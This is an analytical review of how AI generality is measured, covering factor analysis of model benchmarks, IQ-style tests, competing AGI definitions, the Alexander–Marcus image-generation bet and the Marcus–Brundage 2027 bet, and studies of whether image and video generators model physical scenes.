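Psychologists also use "general intelligence" to mean a single factor that affects performance on many mental tests, rather than a long list of abilities. Charles Spearman proposed this factor, which he called *g*, in 1904 to explain his observation that people who do well on one test tend to do well on others. Statisticians measure its strength by calculating how much of the variation in all the scores a single dimension can account for.

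Suppose many people take four tests, and every pair of tests correlates at 0.8. Scale the scores so that each test has a variance (a measure of spread) of 1, which makes the total variance 4. Now add up each person's four scores and halve the sum, which is the correct scaling for four equal weights. The variance of this combined score is:

¼ × (4 + 12 × 0.8) = 3.4

The 4 comes from the four tests, and the 12 from the six pairs of tests, each counted twice. Since 3.4 is 85 per cent of 4, the first factor accounts for 85 per cent of the variance. If the correlations were 0.5, it would account for 62.5 per cent, and if they were zero, 25 per cent.

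*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the figure for people is usually between 40 and 60 per cent. This does not show that the brain contains a single thing called general intelligence. Results in running, swimming and sit-ups would also correlate, though they depend on the heart, lungs and many different muscles.

Krakauer applied the same analysis to language models, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of tests. He collected scores for 39 models from 2019 to 2025 on 14 benchmarks, but more than half of the scores were missing. Nineteen models had results on all five of his main benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and advanced science. One factor accounted for 90 per cent of the variance. Some of that reflects newer models being better at everything, and when he removed the trend over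 time, the figure was 77 per cent.

He then compared models from the same period. Among seven released between March 2023 and March 2024, the first factor accounted for 92 per cent. Among seven from the following six months, its share fell to 77 per cent, although the average score rose from 59 to 80 per cent. Krakauer attributes the fall to companies beginning to specialise after all following the same approach. For later models the share was 64 per cent, but that figure is based on only four models and four benchmarks. He also found signs of a second factor, but his statistical checks did not confirm it.

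Seven models is a very small sample, and the fall in correlation could have another cause. As models approach full marks on a benchmark, their scores differ less, which can weaken correlations even if no company has specialised.

Krakauer also removed the general factor from the scores and found that seven of the ten pairs of benchmarks now correlated negatively, and that the average correlation was −0.24. He took this as a sign of trade-offs between abilities. But when five tests contribute about equally to a factor, as these did, removing it leaves an average correlation of roughly −0.25 regardless of the models' abilities, so the average is no evidence of trade-offs. The individual correlations are more interesting, because competition mathematics still correlated positively with advanced science, and school mathematics with programming.

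The larger problem is that the general factor describes a group of models, not any single model. If every model could do everything a person can, equally well, there would be no differences to analyse and so no factor. A rise or fall in G therefore doesn't show whether models are moving toward AGI or away from it.

### IQ tests for models

In *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026) adapted parts of a standard adult IQ test for six models of the GPT-4 generation, and clinical psychologists scored the answers. Five of the six models reached the 99th percentile on verbal comprehension, and all six did on working memory. On visual puzzles, five scored below the 1st percentile, and the sixth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored at the 10th.

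Because the human test was too easy in some areas and too hard in others, the researchers wrote nine new tests with 428 questions in all. Some required models to keep track of as many as 1,600 items. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of the six Gemini models they tested.

| Test | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting digits in reverse order | 39 | 89 | 100 |
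| Algebra problems in words | 46 | 90 | 97 |
| Algebra problems in pictures | 31 | 69 | 97 |
| Completing visual patterns | 29 | 62 | 80 |
| Finding what is missing from a picture | 53 | 63 | 80 |

Galatzer-Levy and colleagues conclude that the models' grasp of visual scenes "remained largely stagnant", and that scaling alone may not overcome the limits of their design. That conclusion fits the older models much better than the newest one, Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 2026. It did as well on algebra in pictures as on algebra in words, and it scored 80 per cent at finding missing parts, 27 points above the oldest model. The missing-parts test has only 49 pictures, so the plausible range for that score is wide, from 65 to 90 per cent. The paper also gives no human scores for the new tests, so it doesn't show how 80 per cent compares with human performance.

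### Whether human tests suit machines

A short test can reveal a lot about a person because people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others. Someone who can repeat a long series of digits backwards is probably also good at following complicated instructions. A language model can look back at the digits in its prompt, so its perfect score may not indicate any other ability. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues warn against assuming that abilities are related in models as they are in the brain.

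The human list may also divide abilities in the wrong places. Musser notes that people with brain damage can lose the ability to speak or understand words and still do mathematics or play chess. Agüera y Arcas says that language and reasoning are not so cleanly separated in language models.

In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) propose measuring generality directly instead of trying to measure intelligence. They found that the models with the best ARC-AGI scores were often not the ones that did best on practical tasks or whose answers people preferred. They would measure generality as average performance over a wide range of tasks, together with how performance changes as the tasks get harder. The second measure can distinguish between two models with the same average when one fails only on the hardest problems and the other sometimes fails on trivial ones.

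Measuring generality by performance on a sample of tasks requires no theory of the mind, but somebody still has to choose the tasks and decide how much each should count. A model would look very general on a sample of office work and hardly general at all on a sample of housework. The popularity of a model's answers is also a poor check on a test of reasoning, because people may prefer an answer for its tone.

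In response to the objection about human tests, Burnell and colleagues say that their tests would measure what a system can do, regardless of how it works inside. This is convincing when a system fails, because a machine that cannot plan will be bad at organising a wedding, however different it is from a brain. Success is harder to interpret, because the system may have passed in a way that does not work on other tasks. Burnell and colleagues would therefore test each faculty with several kinds of task, and they accept that researchers still have to show how well the results predict performance in real work.

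### One model under every definition

GPT-6 Astra prompted claims in September 2026 that AGI had arrived. Goertzel, who has been using the model, told Musser that it only does things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. Agüera y Arcas thinks AGI arrived years earlier, with the first models that could use language.

There is a good case that Astra is "Competent" at writing and programming on DeepMind's levels. But *Defining AI Agents* notes that a general system on these levels should also be able to learn new skills, and Astra's weights do not change while people use it. Whether it qualifies as general depends on how far notes and long prompts can replace learning through weight changes. If these substitutes do not count as learning, Astra could score at most 90 on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues. Astra probably doesn't meet OpenAI's definition of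 AGI, because it can't do most physical work. Applying Chollet's measure would require an account of what Astra learned from.

The definitions differ even more on what would count as further progress. Suppose the next version of Astra improved in only one of three ways.

| Definition | It makes better pictures | It proves another famous theorem | It learns a job by doing it, and remembers |
|---|---|---|---|
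| Chollet | Only if it needed less training to do so | Only if its training had not prepared it for the problem | Yes, if it needs little practice |
| DeepMind's levels | As one skill among many | As one skill among many | Yes, as part of generality |
| DeepMind's ten faculties | No | Barely, since the comparison is with ordinary adults | Yes, under learning and memory |
| OpenAI | Yes, if it outperforms paid illustrators | Barely, since few people do this for a living | Yes, for every job it can learn |
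| Hendrycks and colleagues | By one point at most, if it starts from GPT-5's level | No, since GPT-5 had full marks | By up to ten points |

Of these definitions, only OpenAI's could make better pictures count for much in themselves. Under the others, better pictures matter mainly if the training that produced them also made the model better at understanding visual input or learning something new.

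## Predictions since 2022 and the wager on image generation

Scott Alexander's exchange with his reader Vitor in June 2022 ended in a $100 bet. Vitor blamed DALL-E 2's failures on its lack of a world model and called the problem "AI-complete", meaning that solving it would take AI about as capable as a person. He thought language models had the same weakness and did well only when a request was vague, as with poetry or fanciful stories.

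Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, Alexander's account of the wager, gives the terms. On 1 June 2025, Alexander or his opponent would give five captions to the best image generator of the day, as chosen by Alexander, and make ten pictures for each. Alexander would win if at least one picture was correct in every detail for three or more of the captions. If the two disagreed, the writer Gwern would decide. Robots could stand in for people, because some generators refused to draw humans.

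| Caption, in short | DALL-E 2, June 2022 | Imagen, September 2022 | DALL-E 3, January 2024 | Imagen 3, late 2024 | GPT-4o, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stained glass: woman in a library, raven on her shoulder, key in its beak | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Oil painting: man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Digital art: child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
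| 3D render: astronaut in space holding a fox that wears lipstick | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Pixel art: farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Total** | **0** | **1** | **2** | **3** | **5** |

DALL-E 2 tended to choose the most plausible arrangement, such as putting the lipstick on the astronaut.

### The premature victory

Alexander announced in September 2022 that Imagen had won him the bet with its pictures of the cat, the llama and the farmer. Many readers disagreed, and Edwin Chen of the data-labelling company Surge AI had ten of its graders judge each picture. Nine accepted the best cat picture. They split evenly on the llama because the "bell" looked more like a globe. None thought the robot with the basketball looked like a farmer, and most thought the ball was orange.

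Surge AI also showed people the pictures without the captions and asked them to guess the captions. This is a good check because someone who already knows the caption tends to find what it describes. None of the published guesses mentioned lipstick on the fox or a bell on the llama's tail. Another twenty graders compared the two systems and preferred Imagen on three captions and DALL-E 2, which had scored zero, on the other two, so Imagen was barely ahead.

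Marcus (2022), in *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley’s Sharpest Minds?*, objected to the design of the bet as well as the result. He argued that five captions were very few, and that Alexander had tried several generators and reported the best score. Winoground, the larger test of word order, had 1,600 items, and people got about 90 per cent of them right. Marcus also thought that accepting one success in ten tries was far too generous. Alexander withdrew his claim and agreed that Marcus had made some useful points about how much anyone can learn from five examples.

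The rule was generous. If every scene is equally hard and every picture is an independent try, a generator that gets a scene right once in 15 tries has about an even chance of at least one success in ten pictures, and so of winning the bet. One that gets it right once in five tries would win 99 per cent of the time.

GPT-4o did much better than the rule required, getting all five captions right on the first try. A generator with a 50 per cent chance on each caption would do that only 3 per cent of the time. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won, though he counted the basketball as red only after allowing for a yellow tint over the picture. Alexander now thought the graders had been right to reject the older pictures, because the systems that made them had got some details right by coincidence.

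Alexander also gave GPT-4o a harder caption, which combined the fox, the lipstick, the basketball and the raven with its key, and added a newspaper with a headline about the bet. The model still made mistakes. Alexander compared them to the mistakes of a person who hears a long instruction once and can't hold all of it in mind, though he admitted he could not prove the comparison. He expected the problem to go away once a model could draw part of a picture, check it against the caption and continue.

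### Marcus's reply

Marcus replied the next day in *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, accepting that Alexander had won and that the field had made some progress. He found GPT-4o "markedly better than DALL-E 2", and it correctly drew a scientist in a nightclub with a blue frisbee that had a red basketball on top. But he denied that five correct captions showed, as Alexander claimed, that AI had mastered compositionality in images. He called this a motte and bailey, in which someone proves a modest claim and then acts as if they had proved a much bolder one.

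He had stayed out of the bet in 2022 because he thought it was "a stupid bet". He argued that a generator can memorise anything and developers can make extra training data for any problem they know about, so success on captions that have been public for three years is weak evidence that a generator can handle captions in general. He added that different mechanisms can produce the same output, which is why psychologists rarely draw conclusions from a few examples.

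Marcus then tried captions of his own. One described five characters on a stage, from left to right: a person with one arm, a dog with five legs, a three-headed bear, a child carrying a donkey, and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels. GPT-4o failed four times in a row. In the first picture, the man had both arms, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had a wheel. GPT-4o also misread its own picture when Marcus asked it to find the errors. He collected half a dozen clear failures in less than an hour. He predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027 because of limits inherent in language models, and he offered Alexander a new bet on it.

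Marcus is right about mastery, and the failures with the harder fox caption support him. But searching for failures can make a good generator look poor, which is the opposite fault to that of Alexander's rule. A determined critic can easily try a hundred difficult captions, and has an 87 per cent chance of finding at least one failure even if the generator gets 98 per cent of such captions right. A fairer measure would compare the generator's failure rate on new captions of a stated difficulty with the rate for people.

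### Whether the developers had trained on the answers

Marcus's most serious objection is contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies of them in a model's training data. A developer that collects web pages will pick up the captions, but most pages that discussed those captions showed wrong pictures, which would not teach a generator to draw the right ones. A developer could also have made correct pictures on purpose and trained on those. OpenAI doesn't publish its training data, so nobody outside the company can rule this out.

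Some of the best evidence that contamination isn't the whole explanation comes from Marcus himself. He reports in *Image generation* that Google's Imagen 4 failed all four times he asked it for a horse riding an astronaut in June 2025. That was probably the best-known caption of its kind, and it had embarrassed Google in particular. If developers routinely trained on their critics' examples, this should have been one of the first Google used.

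Changing the captions is a more direct test. A reader of Astral Codex Ten asked ChatGPT to illustrate a horse riding a cowboy and an altered version of a caption about stacked blocks that the first Imagen had failed to draw correctly. Both pictures were correct. The same reader got many errors with a newer caption from Marcus, which described a woman writing with her left hand and wearing a watch that shows 3:20. Image generators nearly always draw watches showing 10:10, as advertisements do.

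In the most useful comparison, *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (Davis, 2025), Ernest Davis gave GPT-4o 17 captions that he had tried on ChatGPT in November 2024. Both times, ChatGPT had three chances at each caption, and Davis explained what was wrong after each failure. It failed on eleven captions the first time and four when retested eight months later. It could now draw a rabbit with four ears, a violin without a bridge, and the white bicycle with green wheels from Marcus's essay on parts and their uses.

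Those captions dated from the autumn of 2022. Marcus had published his at the time, but ChatGPT was still failing the green wheels caption two years later, so publicity alone had done little to help. The generator, however, had changed in the meantime.

The remaining failures were different in that GPT-4o drew what the caption named but got wrong something that followed from it. When Davis asked for a bicycle with no wheels, it eventually removed the wheels but drew a chain that could not work. When he asked for a coffee cup with many holes, it drew one full of coffee, which would have poured out. Avoiding such errors requires something closer to the understanding of the world that Marcus had wanted to test.

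### Image generators in 2026

Willison (2026), a programmer who tests new models on his blog, posted a picture from OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0 in which a horse rides an astronaut, who rides a pelican, which rides a bicycle. A single picture doesn't give a success rate, but the request is considerably harder than the one Imagen failed in 2022.

In *ChatGPT Images 2.0 Still Can’t Draw the Seven-legged Spider I Want*, Keleher describes asking the same generator for a spider without its left front leg. It left out a different leg, which was still better than what earlier generators had produced for Keleher. A more skilled user later got the right spider after a few attempts.

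Nobody seems to have published a new run of Marcus's five characters, but *LogicVal* (2026), a benchmark from October, tests similar abilities. Its captions follow logical templates, so a checker can decide whether a picture satisfies them. Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Image got perfect scores on most templates about single objects and on most plain counts. Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 both did worst when a requirement depended on the layout of the scene, such as a rule that every ball to the left of a cube must be red. On the hardest template of this type, Gemini scored 0.2 out of 1 and GPT-Image-2 scored zero. When counting also involved relations, Gemini's score fell from 1.0 to between 0.4 and 0.6 on four of six templates. These scores are all multiples of 0.2, so each probably comes from only a few pictures.

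*DynEval* (July 2026) found that current generators handle ordinary spatial relations well but still have trouble with counting, and with attributes in scenes that contradict experience, such as objects of unusual relative size. The paper attributes these failures to a reliance on what scenes usually look like. The same reliance caused the error with the astronaut's lipstick in 2022, though it now takes a harder caption to reveal it.

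OpenAI has already replaced GPT-Image-2. Meow Apps, which compares image generators, lists version 2.5 from September 2026 and a later 2.6. Even so, Marcus's prediction about the end of 2027 looks likely to come true, at least for someone who knows what kind of caption to try. That would not confirm his reason for it, because people could still find failures whether the cause is a limit inherent in language models or a skill that is still improving.

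### Lists of errors in language models

The wager repeated an argument that Marcus and Alexander were already having about text. In January 2020 Marcus had published a list of questions that GPT-2 got wrong, and that August he and Davis published another for GPT-3. In one example from the second list, someone adds a little grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it, and GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, GPT-3 had a lawyer with stained trousers decide to wear a bathing suit to court.

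In June 2022, Alexander tested a newer version of GPT-3 on both lists. It passed most of the first and scored 4.5 out of 6 on a sample from the second. In its answer to the juice question, the person now just took a sip to see how it tasted. Alexander also tried a similar question in each case to check whether OpenAI had added Marcus's examples, and found no sign that it had.

In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus relayed an objection from Davis that applies to all such lists. Alexander had retested only the questions that the old version got wrong, so he could not see whether any other answers had become worse. If a model answers at random and is right half the time, a critic who asks 100 questions will find about 50 failures. Asking the same model those 50 questions again will produce about 25 correct answers, even though the model has not improved. When Davis reran the full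 set of questions, he found a much smaller improvement than Alexander had, and some backsliding.

In March 2023 a forum user gave GPT-4 all fifteen questions that Alexander had used, and it answered every one correctly. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because a model with an even chance on each question would do that less than once in 30,000 attempts. But the questions may have been in GPT-4's training data, since they had been online for years.

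In 2022, Marcus said the real issue was whether the general problems would persist, whatever happened to the particular sentences. He offered to bet that he and Davis would find many failures of physical and causal reasoning within a day of getting access to GPT-4. Alexander declined the bet on Astral Codex Ten because he also expected them to find those failures. Alexander's prediction that known mistakes would disappear and Marcus's prediction that new ones would turn up both came true.

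The stronger sceptical prediction is that a model may learn to answer a particular question but will fail on easy ones similar to it. *2025 in AI predictions*, one of a yearly series that grades forecasts, includes an example from Jessica Taylor. In 2023 she chose a puzzle that involves writing a sequence of twenty words with a certain pattern of repetitions. She thought AI might solve that exact puzzle by 2025, but probably not every similar problem that people find easy. She later marked her prediction false and said she had underestimated progress, especially from reasoning models.

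### LeCun's object on the table

Yann LeCun made a bolder prediction in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman in January 2022. He gave the example of an object on a table, which moves with the table when someone pushes it. LeCun said he believed no text in the world explains this, because it is too obvious to write down, so a model trained only on text would never learn it, even one as powerful as a "GPT-5000".

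ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and it and its successors answered LeCun's question correctly. His description of the example was online by then, so the exact question had become a poor test. But the models could also handle versions with other objects and furniture, and they could explain the role of friction. Text evidently contains a lot of indirect information about how objects move, in stories, accident reports and physics exercises.

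This is a clearer refutation than the wager, because LeCun said "never" and gave a reason that applied to every model of a certain kind. His broader claim survives in a weaker form. A model that answers correctly in words may still be unable to control a robot arm to push a real table, and his own company is trying to build that ability.

### What a corrected failure says about the diagnosis

A critic who points out a failure usually claims both that the system cannot do something and that the way it works is the reason. A later system's success is evidence against the second claim only if that system works the same way and also succeeds on new examples.

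The wager meets the second condition fairly well but the first one badly. In 2022 Alexander expected that a DALL-E 3 that was "a lot bigger but otherwise basically no different" would solve the problem, but the actual DALL-E 3 scored two out of five. For GPT-4o, OpenAI moved image generation into the language model itself, whereas DALL-E had been a separate diffusion system. Because the design changed substantially, the bet does not show that size alone was enough. The result fits better with Alexander's other guess, that a better language model would solve most of the trouble. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* (June 2022), Marcus gave an 80 per cent chance that AI would need to manipulate symbols explicitly, against Alexander's 34 per cent. GPT-4o's success did not obviously require this, and nothing OpenAI has published suggests that the model generates images that way.

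Vitor's diagnosis held up less well than Marcus's. He thought following these captions required AI as capable as a person, but GPT-4o followed them, and hardly anyone thinks it was that capable. The captions must have been easier than he believed, which also makes Alexander's victory less significant. Passing an AI-complete test would have been overwhelming evidence of progress toward AGI, but passing this easier one is evidence of a better grasp of sentences about scenes. The test therefore mattered less than both sides had assumed in 2022.

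The record is more damaging to the view that each new failure marks a permanent limit. In December 2024 Marcus and Davis wrote that connecting language robustly with the visual world might take "altogether new approaches to learning language". Seven months later Davis recorded the drop from eleven failures to four. That drop doesn't refute their claim, which was about connecting the two robustly, and *LogicVal* gives the claim some support. But anyone who now cites a failure as evidence of a basic limit should say in advance which systems the limit applies to and what result would disprove it.

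### The bet on 2027

Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, which they published on 30 December 2024, lists ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. At those stakes, Brundage needs about a 91 per cent chance of winning to break even on average.

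Four of the tasks are things that an ordinary adult might do:

- follow a new film, including its plot twists and when to laugh
- read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text
- write short biographies and obituaries without making anything up
- learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours.

Two tasks are at the level of a human expert: writing persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases, and reliably producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description. The last four are at the limit of what people can do: writing books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, writing screenplays worthy of an Oscar, making scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, and turning proofs from mathematical papers into a form a computer can check. The first three of these four must be done with little or no human involvement.

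This bet avoids several weaknesses of the image bet. A panel of judges has months to decide, a separate system built for each of the ten tasks would not count, and both men agreed beforehand that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality. They left out robots so that the result would not depend on hardware.

*2025 in AI predictions* says Marcus was right to expect that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025, though it says AI could perhaps do the one about novels. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) put the number solved as of September 2026 at "approximately zero". He is one of the two parties to the bet, and the judges have not ruled on anything. His count also looks too low now, at least for the task about proofs, because Claude wrote the Riemann proof in Lean two months later. However, the bet requires success on all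 20 of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics.

Brundage will probably still lose. Even if AI does all six of the easier tasks and the one about proofs, he still needs it to produce a prize-worthy book, screenplay or discovery. The Riemann proof does not seem to qualify as a discovery, because a mathematician guided Claude for months. In an early forecast on the prediction site Metaculus, 54 people gave Marcus an 83 per cent chance of winning.

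A win for Marcus would therefore provide little evidence about whether AI had become more general since 2024. Most people could not write a prize-winning novel or screenplay either, and a system that did seven of the ten tasks would be far more general than any that existed when the two men made the bet.

Forecasts of AI in general have been wrong in both directions. Most of the predictions about 2025 that the yearly review graded were too optimistic. In 2024, for example, Elon Musk said AI would probably be smarter than any single human within a year. According to the review, though, people who make striking predictions about the near future tend to be those who expect a lot from it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared the forecasts of whole groups with what happened over the 18 months to October 2026. AI researchers underestimated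 progress. The public underestimated it by more, as did the superforecasters, who have the best record on world events. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, by a small margin.

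## Whether image and video generators model the world, and whether that adds to general ability

Mistakes like GPT-4o's coffee cup, which is full despite its many holes, are hard to interpret, and so are correct pictures, because a generator may represent a scene and then draw it, or may only reproduce patterns of pixels that usually go with the words. To find out, researchers have looked inside the networks and built tests whose cases differ from the training data in known ways.

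### Depth inside Stable Diffusion

In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) examined an early version of Stable Diffusion, the generator that Marcus had asked for a bicycle without wheels. They tested whether it had learned to represent which parts of a scene are near and which are far, although its developers had trained it on flat pictures and captions, with no information about distance.

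The researchers used a linear probe, a formula that multiplies each number in one part of the network by a weight and adds up the results. The probe can compute very little by itself, so if it gives the right depth, the network must already hold that information in a simple form. They generated 1,000 pictures and discarded any that were offensive, badly distorted or without real depth, such as comic art. They fitted the probes on 246 of the remaining 617 and tested them on the other 371.

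One probe separated the main object from the background. It scored 0.85 for overlap with the correct answer, calculated as twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas, so a perfect score is 1. Similar probes scored at most 0.30 on a network with random weights. A second probe estimated relative distance across the picture, with a typical error of 0.47, compared with 0.95 for the random network.

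The generator took 15 steps to turn noise into a picture. After five steps, the first probe scored 0.84, though a person would have seen little but static. A standard depth-estimation program could not get usable estimates from the unfinished pictures until step 11.

A probe may find information that the network never uses. To test for this, Chen and colleagues kept the caption and starting noise the same but altered the network's internal numbers during the first five steps until the probe placed the main object somewhere else. Across about 1,850 pictures made this way, the object's median overlap with its intended new position was 0.69, compared with 0.46 if it had not moved.

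The correct answers came from other AI programs, because nobody can measure distances in a scene that never existed. The researchers also excluded distorted pictures, in which the generator was most likely to have represented the scene wrongly. And depth is one of the simplest facts about a scene, whereas Marcus wanted to know whether generators represent what wheels are for. But the experiment refutes the idea that such a generator goes from words to pixels with nothing corresponding to a scene in between. This version of Stable Diffusion is long out of date, but it still shows what training on flat pictures can produce.

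### Laws of motion or the nearest example

A video generator has to get movement right as well. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained small generators from scratch on videos of simulated shapes, so they knew exactly what the training videos contained. In the simplest task, a ball crosses the screen at constant speed. The generator receives three frames, enough to work out the speed, and has to produce the rest.

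A model with 310 million parameters, trained on three million videos, had an average velocity error of 0.012 on balls whose size and speed fell within the training range. That is almost perfect, because measuring the speed itself introduced an error of 0.010. Outside the training range, the error was 0.427. More data did not reliably reduce the error outside the range. For a smaller model, that error was 0.433 with 30,000 videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with three million.

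Kang and colleagues concluded from the errors that the generators were imitating the most similar training example and had not learned a law of motion. After training only on fast balls, a generator tended to speed up a slow one. When the training videos also included mirror images, so that balls moved both ways, a slow ball sometimes turned round halfway. After training on red balls and blue squares, a generator turned a blue ball into a blue square and a red square into a red ball in all 1,400 tests. The researchers concluded that colour counted most towards similarity, followed by size, speed and shape.

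The generators did better at combining familiar things. In another experiment, each scene had four of eight kinds of object, which gives 70 possible combinations. The largest model produced physically implausible videos for 67 per cent of unfamiliar combinations after training on six of the 70, and for 10 per cent after training on 60. Kang and colleagues recommend more varied combinations rather than simply more data. But each combination came with 100,000 videos, so the experiment increased both at once and can't separate their effects.

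These models were tiny and had seen only simple shapes. Commercial generators train on enormous amounts of real video, so fewer everyday events fall outside the range of their training data. If they work the same way, they will look better every year because they have a close example for more cases, but they will still fail on truly new ones. That possibility matters for AGI, which requires dealing with new situations. The experiment shows that a model can produce accurate-looking motion without having learned any physical law, but it can't show that larger generators have learned none.

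### Filmed experiments

Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025), in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, tested video generators on real events. Their benchmark, Physics-IQ, has 66 experiments with solids, liquids, light, heat and magnets. In one, a rubber duck in the middle of a row of dominoes interrupts their fall. The researchers ran every experiment twice and filmed each run from three angles. A generator receives either the first three seconds of a video or a single frame, usually with a description, and has to produce the next five seconds.

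The score mainly compares where, when and how much things move in the generated video and in the real film, with a penalty for pixel differences. Because no experiment repeats exactly, a score of 100 means the video matches the film as closely as a second take of the same experiment does.

The best of the first eight systems scored 29.5. Sora, OpenAI's video generator, came last with 10.0, though its videos looked the most real. When Gemini 1.5 Pro was asked to pick the generated video from a pair, it was right 56 per cent of the time for Sora and 87 per cent for the least convincing system. In one video from another generator, Runway Gen 3, every frame looks good but the sequence is impossible. Someone lowers a burning match into a glass of water, and a candle appears from nowhere and catches fire.

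Motamed and colleagues concluded that physical understanding was unrelated to visual realism. The evidence for that is weaker than it sounds, because with only eight systems a correlation has to exceed about 0.7 to be statistically significant. Sora also often cut to another camera angle, which lowers its score sharply even if the physics is right. The results do show that a system can make very realistic videos and still predict events badly.

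Scores on the original test have since roughly doubled. *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models* (2026) describes how to raise them without retraining the generator, by using a separate world model to steer it and pick the most plausible of several videos. The highest scores come from *Cosmos 3* (2026), a paper on a family of models from the chip company NVIDIA.

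| System | From one frame | From three seconds of video |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the first eight, January 2025 | 22.8 | 29.5 |
| Generator with a separate world model, January 2026 | – | 62.0 |
| Cosmos3-Super, June 2026 | 43.8 | 59.7 |
| Cosmos3-Super, choosing among several videos | 48.9 | 63.4 |

The gain from choosing among outputs suggests that generators can produce a more plausible version of an event than their first. The separate model used in this method was V-JEPA 2, from LeCun's former team at Meta. LeCun prefers this kind of world model and considers the kind of generator it improved here a mistake.

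An audit gives reasons to distrust the exact numbers. Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, found unclear or wrong descriptions for 69 of the 198 test videos, and movements unrelated to the experiment in 59. They corrected both problems and changed the scoring so that every video counts equally. On the corrected test, six newer generators scored about 25 to 35. These scores cannot be compared with those in the table, and the six did not include Cosmos3-Super.

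The audit's strangest result was that Sora 2's score on the original test fell from 42.8 in October 2025, soon after its release, to 12.7 in April 2026. Better descriptions, which reduced unwanted camera movement, raised it to 25.3. OpenAI may have changed the system in the meantime, but it is hard to believe that the generator lost most of its grasp of physics when a few added phrases about the camera recovered about 40 per cent of the drop. Rädsch and colleagues had only one run from October, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

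Comparing a generator to a single film can also favour the less accurate generator. Generators can score higher on physics benchmarks when they use fewer denoising steps, and *What One Sample Cannot See* (2026) examines whether this is because their videos then vary less. To see how less variation could help, suppose a block is equally likely to land one metre to the left or one metre to the right, and the error is the squared distance between where the generator puts it and where it landed in the film. A generator that gets the physics right, and so produces each outcome half the time, has an average error of 2. One that always puts the block in the middle, where it never lands, has an error of only 1.

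Other tests from 2026 had similar results. *Apple-π* (2026) found that video generators do better when an event involves a single law, such as gravity, than when the result of one law becomes the starting point for another. They also did worse on real scenes than on simulated ones. The Decoder's *new benchmark confirms ai video generators look stunning* reports that WorldReasonBench, from Tsinghua University, found a gap between visual quality and understanding in Sora 2, Seedance 2.0 and Veo 3.1. In the article's example, a generator has to show an apple dropping from a branch, and one of the mistakes it lists is the apple falling in a straight line instead of a curve. But a dropped apple does fall in a straight line, so people who judge these videos can also get the physics wrong.

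*A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that an apple may fall in a generated video because the model has learned how objects move, or only because the prompt says that it falls. A correct fall may therefore be weak evidence that the model has learned how objects move. Physics-IQ mostly avoids this problem because its descriptions do not reveal what happens next.

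### Solving puzzles by making videos

Google DeepMind ran a more ambitious test on its video generator, Veo 3. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025), researchers gave it a picture and an instruction, such as to move a dot through a maze without crossing the walls, and checked whether the resulting video showed the solution. Other tasks included finding the edges of objects and completing symmetrical patterns. The researchers had not trained Veo 3 for any of these tasks. They expected a single model to replace many specialised programs in machine vision, as a single language model had done for text.

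Veo 3 solved 78 per cent of small mazes at least once in ten attempts. Veo 2, released about half a year earlier, solved 14 per cent. Alexander's bet used the same generous rule. If all the mazes were equally hard, these results would imply a success rate per attempt of about 14 per cent for Veo 3 and less than 2 per cent for Veo 2. That is fast improvement from a very low level, but a simple maze-solving program is right every time.

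In Veo, a language model also rewrites each request before the video generator starts. The researchers acknowledged that this language model probably solved some of the tasks. But they found that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably solve the mazes from the picture alone, so the video generator probably solved those.

The result is relevant to the dispute because Veo 3 did more than make an attractive video. It found the right path through a maze, which required keeping track of walls and positions for several seconds. But language models can also solve mazes by writing a program, so the result does not show that generating videos gives a system an ability it could not get another way.

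### Making without understanding

Motamed and colleagues cite the physicist Richard Feynman's remark that he did not understand what he could not create. If that is right, an AI that understands the world must be able to create convincing scenes, but an AI that can create them does not necessarily understand them.

*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) argues that this second step fails for AI. People usually find it easier to recognise a good answer than to produce one. Most readers, for example, can follow a novel they could never have written. The researchers asked models to pick the correct answer from a list and to answer questions about text or pictures that AI had generated. The models often matched or beat people at producing answers, but did worse than people on these two tests. The gap varied with the task.

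In the experiments with pictures, the researchers used one system to make the pictures and others to interpret them, because image generators of the time could not answer questions. This half of the study therefore shows that AI in 2023 was better at making pictures than at interpreting them, but it cannot show that any system failed to understand its own pictures.

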